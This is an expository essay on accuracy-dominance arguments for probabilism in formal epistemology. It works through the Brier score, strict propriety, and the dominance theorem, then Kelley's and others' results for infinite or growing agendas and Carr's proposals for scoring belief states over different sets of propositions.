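# Accuracy dominance and coherence when the set of propositions keeps growing

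## Credences, accuracy and the dominance theorem

An accuracy-dominance argument is a philosophical argument that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. It rests on the mathematical result that a person whose degrees of belief break those laws could have held others that are closer to the truth, whatever the truth turns out to be. The standard proofs assume that the person has opinions about a fixed, finite list of propositions. Scientists, juries and forecasters keep encountering hypotheses that were not on any earlier list, so it matters how much of the argument depends on the list staying fixed.

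A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone who is 70% sure they switched off the gas has a credence of 0.7 in that proposition. The agenda is the set of propositions in which a person has credences at a given time. Kelley, in *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets*, calls it an opinion set. A credence function assigns a credence to each proposition on the agenda.

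In this literature, a world is a logically consistent way of settling which propositions on the agenda are true, and it includes no further detail. Suppose the agenda contains the propositions that George Eliot wrote more than five novels and that she wrote more than six. Each could be true or false, but there are only three worlds, because she can't have written more than six novels without writing more than five.

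The laws of probability apply most directly to an algebra, a set of propositions closed under "not", "and" and "or". On an algebra, a credence function obeys them when it gives 1 to every logical truth, 0 to every contradiction, and to "X or Y" the sum of the credences in X and in Y whenever X and Y cannot both be true. This last rule is called finite additivity because it covers only sums of finitely many credences. Most everyday agendas are not algebras. A credence function on such an agenda is coherent if one can extend it, by adding credences in further propositions, to a function that obeys the laws on an algebra containing the agenda. Credences of 0.95 in "more than six novels" and 0.55 in "more than five" are incoherent. Eliot wrote more than five if and only if she wrote exactly six or more than six, so the extension would have to give "exactly six" a negative credence, 0.55 − 0.95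 = −0.4. Full coherence also requires logical omniscience, certainty of every logical truth, which no reasoner with limited computation achieves.

### Measuring inaccuracy

To compare credences with the truth, code a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for grading weather forecasts, takes the difference between each credence and the truth-value of its proposition, squares it, and adds up the squares:

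Brier score of c at world w = Σ (v_w(X) − c(X))²

Here c(X) is the credence in X, v_w(X) is 1 if X is true at w and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over every X on the agenda. Lower scores are better, and a score of 0 is perfect.

A worked case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) has two propositions, A and not-A. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in each. If A is true, their inaccuracy score is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If A is false, the two squares swap places and the score is still 0.52. Credences of 0.5 in each score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 whether A is true or false. The person therefore knows, before finding out anything about A, that credences of 0.5 would be more accurate.

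One credence function strongly dominates another if its inaccuracy is lower in every world. It weakly dominates if its inaccuracy is never higher and is lower in at least one world. The domination in the example is strong.

The argument would fail under some obvious alternatives to squaring. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) compares squaring with the absolute difference. Someone whose credence in E is 0.6 expects a squared penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Announcing 0.65 would raise the expected penalty to 0.2425, and any other departure from 0.6 would also raise it. Under the absolute difference, the expected penalty is 0.48 at 0.6 but only 0.47 at 0.65, so the person has a reason to exaggerate.

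A score is strictly proper if anyone with coherent credences, using those credences to calculate expected inaccuracy, expects them to be less inaccurate than any other credences on the same agenda. The Brier score is strictly proper, but the absolute difference is not, and under it incoherent credences can dominate coherent ones. Suppose exactly one of three propositions is true. Coherent credences of 1/3 in each have a total absolute difference of 4/3 at every world, while incoherent credences of 0 in each have a total of only 1.

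Joyce's *Accuracy and Coherence*, drawing on Allan Gibbard, gives a reason to require strict propriety apart from its delivering the desired result. If a score is not strictly proper, it can lead a person with sensible credences, such as someone about to roll a fair die, to expect other credences to be more accurate. Her own opinions would then give her grounds for not relying on them, so the score seems to be measuring the wrong thing.

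### The theorem and its geometry

Bruno de Finetti proved the basic result for the Brier score in his *Theory of Probability* (1974), and Predd and colleagues extended it to every continuous, strictly proper score that adds up penalties proposition by proposition. For a finite agenda:

- If a credence function is coherent, no other credence function on that agenda dominates it, even weakly.
- If a credence function is incoherent, some coherent credence function on that agenda strongly dominates it.

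A credence function is thus coherent exactly when it is undominated. This result does not need the requirement that penalties add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives a version for any continuous and strictly proper score, crediting Richard Pettigrew and Michael Nielsen among others. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) examines how far the conditions on the score can be weakened.

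The proof is easiest to see geometrically. With n propositions on the agenda, a credence function is a point in n-dimensional space whose coordinates are the credences. Each world is also a point, with a 1 for each proposition true at that world and a 0 for each false one. De Finetti showed that the coherent credence functions are exactly the weighted averages of these world-points, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The weight on a world is its probability, and the credence in a proposition is the total weight of the worlds where it is true.

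For A and not-A, the world-points are (1, 0) and (0, 1), two opposite corners of a square, and the coherent functions form the diagonal between them. The point (0.6, 0.6) lies off the diagonal, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). The Brier score of a credence function at a world is the squared distance between the function's point and the world-point, so we need to prove that moving an incoherent function to the nearest coherent point brings it closer to every world-point.

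Call the incoherent point f, the nearest coherent point g, and any world-point v. The coherent set has no dents, because it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. It follows that the angle at g between the direction of f and the direction of v is at least a right angle; if it were smaller, one could slide from g a little way towards v, stay inside the coherent set, and get nearer to f. Pythagoras' theorem, adjusted for angles of ninety degrees or more, then gives

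distance²(v, f) ≥ distance²(v, g) + distance²(g, f)

In the example, this is 0.52 = 0.50 + 0.02. The last term is positive whenever f is incoherent, so g has a lower score than f at every world.

The Eliot credences illustrate the inequality with three worlds. The first number in each pair is the credence in "more than six". The world-points are (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the coherent set is the triangle between them. The nearest coherent point to (0.95, 0.55) is (0.75, 0.75). The table also includes (0.6, 0.9), the coherent pair that Predd and colleagues use to beat (0.95, 0.55).

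| Novels Eliot wrote | Score of (0.95, 0.55) | Score of (0.75, 0.75) | Score of (0.6, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than six | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.17 |
| Exactly six | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.37 |
| Five or fewer | 1.205 | 1.125 | 1.17 |

Both coherent pairs dominate the incoherent one, so accuracy alone does not determine how an incoherent reasoner should correct their credences. Neither coherent pair dominates the other, because (0.75, 0.75) is more accurate if Eliot wrote more than six novels and (0.6, 0.9) is more accurate if she wrote exactly six.

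That last fact is an instance of the other half of the theorem, which has a short proof. Suppose f is coherent and some g is at least as close to every world-point as f is. The difference between the squared distances to g and to f changes linearly as the target point moves, so g is also at least as close as f to every mixture of world-points. Since f is coherent, it is itself such a mixture, so g is at least as close to f as f is to itself. That distance is 0, so g and f are the same function.

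For other strictly proper scores, the proof is similar but replaces squared distance with a Bregman divergence, d(x, y) = φ(x) − φ(y) − φ′(y)(x − y), where φ is a strictly convex function, one whose graph curves upwards throughout. Setting φ(x) = x² gives the squared difference. Each strictly proper score comes from some φ, and the corresponding divergences all satisfy an inequality like the Pythagorean one.

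### From the theorem to a norm

De Finetti presented the result as a fact about money. Someone who wants to lose as little money as possible names a number for each proposition and pays a penalty fixed by a quadratic score. Suppose they name 0.6 for X and 0.2 for not-X, and the penalty is the average of the two squared errors in dollars. They lose 10 cents if X is true and 50 cents if it is false. Naming 0.7 and 0.3 would have cost them one cent less in either case. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce (1998) objected that arguments of this kind, like the better-known "Dutch book" arguments about bets that guarantee a loss, establish only that incoherence is imprudent, and leave open whether incoherent credences are flawed as a representation of the world.

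Joyce's remedy was to treat inaccuracy as a defect in its own right. A full belief is right or wrong, but a credence is more like an estimate, which can be closer to or further from the truth. If a batter gets five hits, an estimate of three was better than an estimate of two. On this view, a rational person aims for credences that are as accurate as possible. Joyce laid down six conditions on any reasonable measure of inaccuracy, including that moving a credence towards the truth-value of its proposition always reduces inaccuracy. He proved that, on any measure meeting all six, for every incoherent credence function there is a coherent one that is more accurate at every world.

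The dominance theorem is about distances, so the argument needs a bridge premise to reach a conclusion about rationality. The premise is that it is irrational to have dominated credences. Together, the theorem and the premise imply that rational credences must be coherent, a view known as probabilism.

Patrick Maher showed in 2002 that Joyce's defence of one of the six conditions on the measure supported only a weaker condition, under which the theorem is false. In *Accuracy and Coherence* Joyce granted that some of the conditions lacked a good justification and were stronger than necessary. He also granted that the 1998 paper had not adequately defended the claim that coherent credences are undominated or the bridge premise linking domination to irrationality. Predd and colleagues repaired the mathematical part by replacing the six conditions with continuity and strict propriety and proving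 that coherent credences are undominated.

The bridge premise also needed repair. In Pettigrew's example, God offers a player either 2 units of value for certain or a game in which the player names a positive whole number k and receives either 2^(k−1) units or 2 − 1/2^(k−1) units, as God chooses. Naming k + 1 is always better than naming k, so every number is a dominated choice, and the only undominated option is to decline the game. Yet naming a large number does not seem irrational, since the player gets almost 2 units at worst and a very large amount at best. Under Pettigrew's replacement premise, an option is irrational only if it is strongly dominated by an option that is not itself even weakly dominated. The accuracy argument still works on a finite agenda with this premise, because the coherent credences that dominate incoherent ones are themselves undominated.

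Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raise a different worry, that avoiding dominance can conflict with following the evidence. They imagine someone who knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads and who has credence 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Every credence function that dominates this one under the Brier score has a credence other than 0.7 in heads, so moving to any of them seems to take the person away from the evidence. The example works only if the person has no evidence about tails, which is hard to maintain for anyone who knows that the chances of heads and tails sum to 1. A more lasting restriction is that the person's credences must not influence whether the propositions are true. If they do, it is a mistake to compare two credence functions at the same world.

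### A fixed agenda, and what changes when it grows

Predd and colleagues state at the outset that the possibilities and the events are "now fixed for the remainder of the discussion". Three things stay constant throughout the theorem:

- The agenda is a single finite set. With infinitely many propositions the total score can itself be infinite.
- The set of worlds is given in advance, and "whatever happens" means at every world in that set.
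- All rivals have credences in the same propositions. Someone with an opinion about A alone is not in the competition with someone who has opinions about A and not-A.

Learning something new need not change any of this. Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* describes a person who has credence 3/12 that their friend Jan is a liberal, 2/12 that Jan is a centrist and 7/12 that Jan is a conservative. The person then learns for certain that Jan is not a conservative. The standard rule, conditionalization, sets the new credence in X to the old credence in "X and E" divided by the old credence in E, where E is the proposition learned. The old credence in E was 3/12 + 2/12 = 5/12, so the new credences are 3/5, 2/5 and 0. The credences in liberal and centrist keep their old ratio of 3 to 2, and the agenda stays the same.

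Now suppose the person learns nothing about Jan but acquires the concept of a leftist, and with it the proposition that Jan is one. This is awareness growth, in which a person begins to entertain new propositions. Conditionalization does not apply, because the person has no old credence in the new proposition and no evidence to condition on.

Jan the leftist is a case of expansion, because the new possibility lies outside all those considered earlier. In a refinement, awareness growth splits a possibility already considered. In Pettigrew's example, a person has sorted people only into left and right, with credence 4/5 that Jan is on the left and 1/5 that Jan is on the right, and then discovers the distinction between authoritarians and libertarians. "Left" divides into left-authoritarian and left-libertarian, and "right" divides likewise.

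Refinement does not change which of the old credences are coherent. Credences in "left" and "right" must still sum to 1, and 4/5 and 1/5 now have to be divided among the parts. Expansion can change which of the old credences are coherent. Someone with credences of 3/12 in liberal, 2/12 in centrist and 6/12 in conservative is incoherent while those are the only possibilities, because the credences sum to 11/12. Raising each by 1/36 would make them more accurate at all three worlds. If a fourth world is added, at which Jan is a leftist and all three propositions are false, the higher credences are less accurate there. The original three credences are now coherent, with the remaining 1/12 going to leftist, and no other credences in those three propositions dominate them.

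## Dominance when the set of propositions has no upper limit

A reasoner who keeps meeting new propositions has a finite agenda on any given day, but no finite list contains everything they will ever consider. The obvious way to extend the dominance argument to such a reasoner is to score their credences in all these propositions at once. The list of propositions is then countably infinite, meaning its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Kelley points out that people may already have infinitely many credences, because a single rule can supply them. For example, someone can have credence 2^−n that a fair coin would land heads n times in a row, for every n.

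### Repairing a finite part

An incoherent credence function is always incoherent on some finite part of its agenda. Kelley (2023), in *A Contextual Accuracy Dominance Argument for Probabilism*, derives this from an extension theorem in measure theory: if a credence function is coherent on every finite part of its agenda, it extends to a probability function that covers the whole agenda.

This makes a simple repair possible. Suppose the incoherent credences about Eliot's novels, 0.95 in "more than six novels" and 0.55 in "more than five", belong to a function with infinitely many other credences. Replacing both with 0.75 and keeping the rest lowers the pair's Brier score by 0.48 if she wrote exactly six novels and by 0.08 otherwise. The total score therefore falls by at least 0.08 at every world where it was finite and stays infinite at every other world. So the repaired function weakly dominates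 the original if the original has a finite score at even one world, and strongly dominates it if the score is finite at every world.

The repair requires no knowledge of the other propositions, and it still works if more are added later, provided they only describe the old possibilities in new ways. The exception is expansion, which adds new possibilities. In the example of Jan's politics, adding "leftist" made the incoherent credences coherent, so they no longer needed repair.

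Copying can also create a new incoherence. If the same person has credence 0.8 that Eliot wrote more than seven novels, lowering their credence in "more than six" to 0.75 makes the two credences incoherent. Kelley solves this problem for countably infinite agendas and a broad class of additive scores that includes the Brier score. For every incoherent function, some coherent function weakly dominates it, and strongly dominates it if the original score is finite at every world. The proof follows the finite one, using a theorem of Imre Csiszár's to find an infinite-dimensional counterpart to the nearest coherent point. This counterpart obeys the same Pythagorean inequality. If the incoherent function's score is infinite at every world, the proof is shorter. It uses what Kelley calls the omniscient function at a world, which gives credence 1 to everything true there and 0 to everything false.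 This function is coherent and scores 0 at that world, so it weakly dominates any function whose score is infinite everywhere.

Kelley leaves open whether we can always choose a dominating coherent function that is itself undominated. This matters for Pettigrew's version of the bridge premise, which rules out a credence function only if an undominated rival dominates it.

### Coherent credences with infinite scores

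The other half of the finite theorem, that nothing dominates a coherent function, fails. In Kelley's example, a random process will produce a number from 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the agenda consists of "the number is at least N" for every N. The credence in each of these propositions is 1/√(N+1), which is 1 for "at least 0", about 0.71 for "at least 1" and about 0.58 for "at least 2". These credences are coherent because the probability they give to the number being exactly N, 1/√(N+1) − 1/√(N+2), is always positive, and these probabilities sum to 1. The credences also satisfy countable additivity, a stronger axiom that extends the addition rule to infinite lists of mutually exclusive propositions.

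If the number is k, every proposition after "at least k" is false, and a false proposition with credence 1/√(N+1) has a Brier penalty of 1/(N+1). The total therefore includes

1/(k+2) + 1/(k+3) + 1/(k+4) + …

This is the tail of the harmonic series, which grows slowly but without bound. If the number is 0, the first thousand propositions contribute about 6.5 and the first million about 13.4.

By contrast, someone who is certain that the number is 0 has credence 1 in "at least 0" and 0 in every other proposition. If the number is k, they are wrong about k propositions, so their score is k. This score is finite at every world, and their wild guess strongly dominates the careful spread of credences.

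The guesser dominates the careful credences only when the scores are summed over the whole infinite list. On the first m propositions, for any finite m, both functions are coherent, so neither dominates the other. If the number is 10, the guesser has the lower score only once the agenda contains about 8,700 propositions, and larger numbers require even longer agendas. For any finite agenda, the careful credences have the lower score if the number is large enough.

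Kelley's other example assigns credence 0 to every proposition of the form "the number is at most N". Kelley and Neth, in *Accuracy and Infinity*, interpret these credences as opinions about a fair lottery over all the natural numbers. Each number has probability 0, and by finite additivity so does any finite range. But if the number is n, then "at most n" and every later proposition are true, and each adds a penalty of 1, so the total penalty is infinite whatever the number is. Someone certain that the number is 0 is wrong only about the first n propositions, so their total penalty is finite and again lower in every case.

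### The missing world

The lottery credences would be perfectly accurate if the number were larger than every natural number. No world is like that, but no finite part of the agenda rules it out, because a number can exceed any given limit. Kelley's procedure, compactification, adds a world for each pattern of truths and falsehoods that is impossible as a whole but possible in every finite part. At the added world, the lottery credences score 0 and any other credences score more, so the lottery credences are no longer dominated.

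Compactification is a device for proving theorems, since the number drawn will not in fact exceed every number, but it also helps diagnose why credences are dominated. The lottery credences are dominated only because a world is missing. The credences of 1/√(N+1) have an infinite total penalty even at the added world, where every "at least N" is true and the penalties approach 1. They are dominated because they expect their own inaccuracy to be infinite. Kelley proves that coherence and avoiding weak dominance coincide if compactification does not change which coherent functions are weakly dominated and if every coherent function has finite expected inaccuracy.

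Both conditions hold on a countable partition, an infinite list of propositions exactly one of which is true. "The number is exactly N", for every N, is such a list. Coherent credences on it cannot sum to more than 1, so their Brier score never exceeds 2. The lottery credences, with 0 in each proposition, score exactly 1 at every world, and it is easy to check that nothing dominates them. A rival with credences d₀, d₁, d₂, … scores

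1 − 2d_k + Σ d_i²

if the number is k. To do at least as well everywhere, it needs Σ d_i² ≤ 2d_k for every k. But if the sum of the squares is finite, the credences d_k shrink towards 0, so the sum has to be 0 and the rival turns out to be the lottery function itself.

The same opinion about the lottery is therefore undominated when the agenda consists of the propositions "the number is exactly N" for each N, but strongly dominated when it consists of the propositions "the number is at most N". It is hard to believe that the person's rationality depends on which of these agendas we use.

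The results are different for bets. Someone with credence 0 in each number considers $0 a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if that number comes up, but selling every ticket at that price guarantees a loss of $1. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) shows that combining infinitely many such transactions can be worse than abstaining unless the credences are countably additive. Under the conditions of the paper's main theorem, adding up infinitely many strictly proper scores creates no new failures of this sort. As Kelley notes, those conditions include a finite score at every world and a finite expected total, which both of the coherent but dominated functions lack.

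### Shrinking weights

Sean Walsh, in an unpublished manuscript that Kelley discusses, makes every total finite by counting later propositions for less:

Walsh's score of c at w = Σ 2^−i (v_w(p_i) − c(p_i))²

The weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on sum to 1, so no score exceeds 1. With this score, the whole finite theorem holds for every countably infinite agenda. Every incoherent function has a coherent function that strongly dominates it, and no function dominates a coherent one, even weakly.

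The lottery shows how the weights manage this. Let "at most 0" be the first proposition, "at most 1" the second, and so on. If the number is n, the credences of 0 now score

2^−(n+1) + 2^−(n+2) + 2^−(n+3) + … = 2^−n

Any rival must have a positive credence x in some "at most N". Whenever the number is larger than N, that proposition is false and adds 2^−(N+1) x² to the rival's score, however much larger the number is. The lottery score of 2^−n eventually falls below this amount as n increases. So every rival scores worse than the lottery credences at some sufficiently large number, which plays the role of the missing world. The score of the credences of 1/√(N+1) also improves, falling from infinity to about 0.19 if the number is 0.

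One can apply such a score to propositions one has not yet met by assigning weights in order of arrival, so that the i-th proposition entertained gets 2^−i. It must be possible to list the propositions in a sequence, but nobody needs to know in advance what they are. Walsh's theorem holds for every numbering, so renumbering the propositions never makes a coherent function dominated or an incoherent one undominated.

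Most other uses of the score do depend on the order. The thirtieth proposition has less than a billionth of the total weight, and all the propositions after the tenth have less than a thousandth combined, so two people who met the same propositions in different orders can disagree about which of two coherent functions was more accurate. Weights that shrink more slowly only reduce the problem, because any weights with a finite sum must approach zero. If the weights are supposed to reflect importance, the reasoner does need foresight, because they have to decide how much weight to reserve for discoveries whose importance they can't yet judge. A revolutionary theory that arrives late can receive only what remains. Reassigning all the weights whenever a proposition arrives would avoid this, but it would put scores from before and after on different scales.

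Shrinking weights also face an objection of principle, which Kelley develops in the contextual paper. In the finite case, many philosophers find additive scores attractive because they treat credences roughly alike. Each credence contributes according to its distance from the truth, whatever the proposition is about, and none has negligible weight. Kelley captures this last idea by requiring the weights of any infinite set of propositions to have an infinite sum, which amounts to a minimum weight for every credence. Walsh's weights violate this requirement.

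### A dilemma for subjective Bayesians

If every credence has a minimum weight, the problem extends far beyond the two examples. Suppose the agenda is countable and includes, for every finite set of numbers, the proposition that the number is in that set. Kelley and Neth prove that on such an agenda no credence function has a finite score at more than one world. For any two worlds w and v, infinitely many propositions on the agenda are true at w and false at v. A finite score at w requires credences in these propositions to approach 1, which makes the score at v infinite.

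It follows that every function except the omniscient ones is weakly dominated. For example, someone with credence 0.5 that the number is 1 and 0.5 that it is 2 has an infinite score at every world, and their credences are weakly dominated by certainty that the number is 1. Switching to strong dominance does not help, because no function on such an agenda strongly dominates any other, even an incoherent one.

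Kelley and Neth use these failures against subjective Bayesianism, the view that any coherent credences are permissible before evidence comes in. They describe three principles that its supporters have reason to accept:

- A prior credence function is permissible if and only if it is coherent.
- A person may have prior credences in any set of propositions.
- A credence function is not permissible if another one accuracy-dominates it.

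The coherent but dominated credences show that the three principles are inconsistent. Since the first defines the view, a subjective Bayesian has to give up one of the others. The second is not strictly part of the view, but Kelley and Neth argue that it is in the spirit of it. Someone who assigns credences to heads and tails but not to the coin landing on its edge may be less open-minded about odd possibilities, and subjective Bayesians usually tolerate such differences in temperament.

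The simple fixes do not work. Requiring countable additivity excludes the lottery credences but still allows credences of 1/√(N+1), which Kelley and Neth imagine as matching our best physical theory of the energy from a particle collision. Pettigrew's weaker bridge premise does not help, because the dominating functions here are omniscient and therefore undominated. Restricting people to partitions would forbid them to have opinions about both "at most 5" and "exactly 5". Scoring only their credences in single worlds would allow such opinions, but it would not penalize an incoherent credence in "1 or 2".

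Another response is to insist on finitely many credences. Kelley and Neth object that subjective Bayesians rely on infinite agendas elsewhere, citing theorems that show people with different priors coming to agree in the long run and Leonard Savage's derivation of probabilities from preferences. Both usually require credences in infinitely many propositions. This is a good objection to a permanent limit, but it has less force against the observation that a reasoner's agenda is finite at each moment and can always grow. For such a reasoner, the three principles do not conflict at any time, because every coherent credence function they have is undominated on their agenda at that time.

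### Other ways of keeping score

The fault may lie with the Brier score and its relatives, but there are limits to what a replacement could achieve. Pruss (2021) gives a short counting argument about agendas that contain every set of worlds, when there are infinitely many worlds. Assuming the axiom of choice, there are more coherent all-or-nothing credence functions on such an agenda than there are ways of assigning a number to each world. Two of these functions must therefore have identical scores at every world. Their expected scores are then equal under either function, so the scoring rule cannot be strictly proper. A later post by Pruss (2021) adds that no scoring rule on such an agenda gives a better score every time credences move towards the truth.

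These are serious obstacles for a theory of ideal reasoners with opinions about everything. They matter less for someone who meets propositions one after another, because the collection of all sets of worlds is too large to list. Walsh's score is strictly proper on any agenda that can be listed, because its expected value is the weighted sum of the expected penalties for single propositions, and each expected penalty is lowest at one's own credence.

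Nielsen (2022), in *Accuracy and Probabilism in Infinite Domains*, aims for full generality by placing weaker requirements on a score. When expected scores are calculated with a coherent function, that function must do strictly better than any incoherent one, but it may tie with other coherent functions. Nielsen also requires a continuity condition and an upper limit, across worlds, on each coherent function's score. For any score that meets these conditions, every incoherent function is strongly dominated by some coherent function, and no coherent function is even weakly dominated.

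A drawback is that very uninformative scores qualify. Nielsen mentions one that gives 0 to every coherent function and 1 to every incoherent one regardless of the facts. That score has nothing to do with accuracy, and using it to defend coherence would be circular. Nielsen's less trivial example, which came from Pruss, scores coherent functions only by their credences about two chosen worlds. He also concedes that he has no decisive argument for treating ties among coherent functions differently from ties with incoherent ones. Kelley makes the same point, arguing that the existing arguments support either a weaker condition, which permits ties with any function, or full strict propriety.

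Nielsen criticizes Kelley's attempt to handle agendas too large to list, such as all propositions of the form "the coin's bias is between a and b". Kelley replaces the sum of penalties with an integral. Changing a single credence does not change the integral, so the resulting theorem rules out only credence functions that depart from coherence on more than a negligible set of propositions.

Park and Jung, in *Infinite Opinion Sets and Relative Accuracy*, compare two credence functions by taking the difference between their accuracy on each proposition and adding up the differences, rather than computing a separate total for each function. Suppose infinitely many propositions are all true. One person has credence 1 in the first and 0 in the rest, and another has credence 1 in the first two and 0 in the rest. Their Brier totals are both infinite, so the totals don't show that the second person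 is more accurate. The sum of the differences correctly gives the second person an advantage of 1, because they are closer to the truth about the second proposition and equally close on every other. Park and Jung take the idea from Mark Colyvan's treatment of two gambles that both have infinite expected value, although one always pays a dollar more than the other.

This method suits a growing agenda because propositions on which two functions agree drop out of the comparison. The Eliot repair now scores better by at least 0.08 at every world, even where both totals are infinite, so the original score no longer needs to be finite anywhere. The method does not help the credences of 1/√(N+1), because the differences between their penalties and the guesser's still add up to infinity in the guesser's favour. When two functions differ on infinitely many propositions, with gains on some and losses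 on others, the sum of the differences may depend on the order of the propositions or not settle on any value.

### Scoring one question at a time

In the contextual argument, Kelley accepts that some sets of credences may have no legitimate accuracy score. The argument starts from the observation that nobody uses all their credences at once. For example, someone working out the cost of a flight to Mexico can ignore their opinions about the squirrels in their backyard. An epistemic context is the part of an agenda relevant to some question, and it is measurable if at least one legitimate score exists for it.

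One credence function contextually dominates another if it strongly dominates the other in at least one measurable context and the other does not even weakly dominate it in any. Under the contextual dominance principle, credences are irrational if some function contextually dominates them and nothing contextually dominates that function.

Kelley proves that, on an agenda of any size, this principle rules out all and only the incoherent functions. The proof assumes that the accuracy argument works on finite agendas and that all legitimate scores are strictly proper. A second version replaces strict propriety with two other conditions, one on propriety and one on continuity, which are neither stronger nor weaker than strict propriety. Any incoherent function is incoherent in some finite context, where a coherent function strongly dominates it. That coherent function can be extended coherently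 to the whole agenda. Under strict propriety, nothing weakly dominates a coherent function wherever a score exists, so nothing weakly dominates the extension in any measurable context. The principle does not rule out the credences of 1/√(N+1), because nothing dominates them in any finite context, and the ordinary Brier score does not count on their full agenda, where it is not strictly proper.

In 2009, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane had already proved a similar result, that a credence function is coherent exactly when nothing strongly dominates it on any finite part of its agenda. Kelley and Neth doubted that this was enough for an accuracy argument, because a whole can be defective even if all its parts are sound, and because they saw no reason to examine only the finite parts. The contextual argument has an answer to both worries, since it includes every context that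 has a legitimate score, whether finite or infinite. If the full agenda has a legitimate score, it counts as a context too. If it doesn't, there is no fact about the accuracy of the whole that the argument leaves out. The contextual principle also requires a single rival that wins in some context and loses in none, whereas the 2009 result allows a different winner for each finite part.

Kelley deposited a revised version of the paper in December 2025. In its abstract, the principle applies to any context "one might find oneself in", whereas in the 2023 abstract it applied to contexts in which accuracy is well defined. The new wording better fits a reasoner who meets propositions one at a time, because such a person never faces a question that involves infinitely many of their credences. This is an independent reason for the restriction to finite contexts.

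The argument still fits a growing agenda imperfectly. A context is part of some agenda, which could be either today's or the union of all the agendas the reasoner will ever have. If it is today's, the argument requires today's credences to be coherent but does not constrain credences in propositions that have yet to arrive. For a finite agenda, the original theorem already established this. If it is the union, the argument evaluates a complete set of credences that the reasoner never has at any one time. The argument also requires coherence at every stage, so someone whose credences become coherent only in the limit has dominated credences on every day before that.

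The argument also keeps the set of worlds fixed. The safe rival is more accurate in one finite context, and it extends to the rest of the agenda because the new propositions only group the same worlds differently. Expansion adds worlds, and the rival may be less accurate at one of them. To cover expansion, the contexts would have to specify which possibilities are open as well as which propositions are relevant.

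Coherence at each stage does not constrain how credences change from one stage to the next. Suppose someone has credence 0.9 on Monday that Jan is a liberal. On Tuesday they learn the word "leftist", gain no evidence about Jan, and lower that credence to 0.1, dividing the remaining 0.9 among the other possibilities. Both sets of credences are coherent, so neither is dominated on its own agenda. We cannot use Kelley's principle to compare Monday's credences with Tuesday's, because the two agendas differ.

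## Comparing belief states about different propositions

To compare Monday's credences about Jan with Tuesday's, we need a score that covers both agendas. The standard theorem doesn't require such a score, because Kelley and others apply the theorem only to rivals with the same agenda. If agendas can differ, the score must also assign a value to having no attitude to a proposition. Whether adding propositions makes a belief state better or worse depends on that value.

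Carr's *Epistemic Expansions* argues that refusing to compare belief states about different propositions is too cautious. Suppose someone keeps all their credences and adds new ones that match the truth perfectly. Their enlarged belief state is surely at least as accurate as the old one, so at least some belief states about different propositions are comparable. Carr also argues that abandoning a credence is one way of changing it, and that changing a credence without any change in evidence is irrational.

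The second argument supports what Carr calls conceptual conservatism. Its strong form is the view that losing the ability to distinguish between possibilities is always irrational. Carr defends the strong form but relies only on the weaker claims that losing a distinction is sometimes irrational and that gaining one is sometimes permissible. An intermediate version allows losses when evidence changes, including when a person forgets something.

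Bad concepts seem to be a counterexample to the strong form, since it looks sensible to discard a misogynist concept after realizing that it presupposes something false. Carr replies that it is better to keep the concept and refuse to apply it, because someone who discarded it would no longer know exactly what its users believe and would find it harder to argue them out of it.

Carr treats new propositions as finer distinctions among a fixed set of worlds, so her cases are refinements. She separately assumes that the old credences stay the same.

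### Four ways to score a gap

In Carr's main example, someone has credence 0.8 in a true proposition A and 0.2 in not-A. They could also consider a second question and form credence 0.6 in B and 0.4 in not-B. Carr supposes that B is true. The last column of the table shows the scores if B is false.

| Method | A only | A and B, if B is true | A and B, if B is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total Brier score (lower is better) | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
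| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Total accuracy, counting 1 minus each penalty (higher is better) | 1.92 | 3.60 | 3.20 |
| Total Brier score, counting each missing credence as 0.5 (lower is better) | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

On a fixed agenda of n propositions, these methods always agree about which of two credence functions is more accurate. The average Brier score is the total divided by n, total accuracy is n minus that total, and the fourth method has no gaps to fill. The dominance theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer one of them.

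When belief states are scored by total inaccuracy, an uncertain credence always adds a penalty and a missing credence never does, so having no attitude counts as perfect accuracy. A person who thinks only about A therefore dominates a person who thinks about both A and B. By the same reasoning, the first person should drop A too, and end up with opinions only about logical truths and contradictions. Carr takes it as given that a score should not rule out all opinions about matters a person is uncertain about. Walsh's shrinking weights would reduce the later penalties but not eliminate them.

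Averaging in effect gives each gap the average score of the person's existing credences. Someone who is well informed about A therefore worsens their average by forming opinions about B, a harder question, even if they lean the right way on it. Someone with credence 0.5 in both A and not-A has an average penalty of 0.25, and adding the same opinions about B would improve it to 0.205. Carr points out that the well-informed person, once they have opinions about both, would want to abandon those about B. By their own credences, they expect an average penalty of 0.20 if they keep both and 0.16 if they drop B. They could do better still by dropping A as well, because a person with opinions only about logical truths has a perfect average at every world.

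Under total accuracy, by contrast, a gap is as bad as being certain of a falsehood. Any other credence improves the total, so strong conceptual conservatism follows. Carr considers this a reasonable position, but it seems worse to be certain of a falsehood than never to have thought about the matter. The method also rewards incoherent additions. Credence 1 in both B and not-B would raise the total from 1.92 to 2.92. Carr replies that some coherent addition always does better than an incoherent one. Here, credence 0.5 in each would raise the total to 3.42.

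People might also be able to manufacture opinions. Carr imagines giving a friend, Rachel, a separate name for Tuesdays, "Srachel", and considering whether Rachel and Srachel are different people. It would be odd if rationality required this. Carr replies that inventing a name may be a practical act rather than an epistemic one, and that the name may not mark any new distinction. If it does, an ideal reasoner, who doesn't suffer from mental clutter, might be better off with the distinction.

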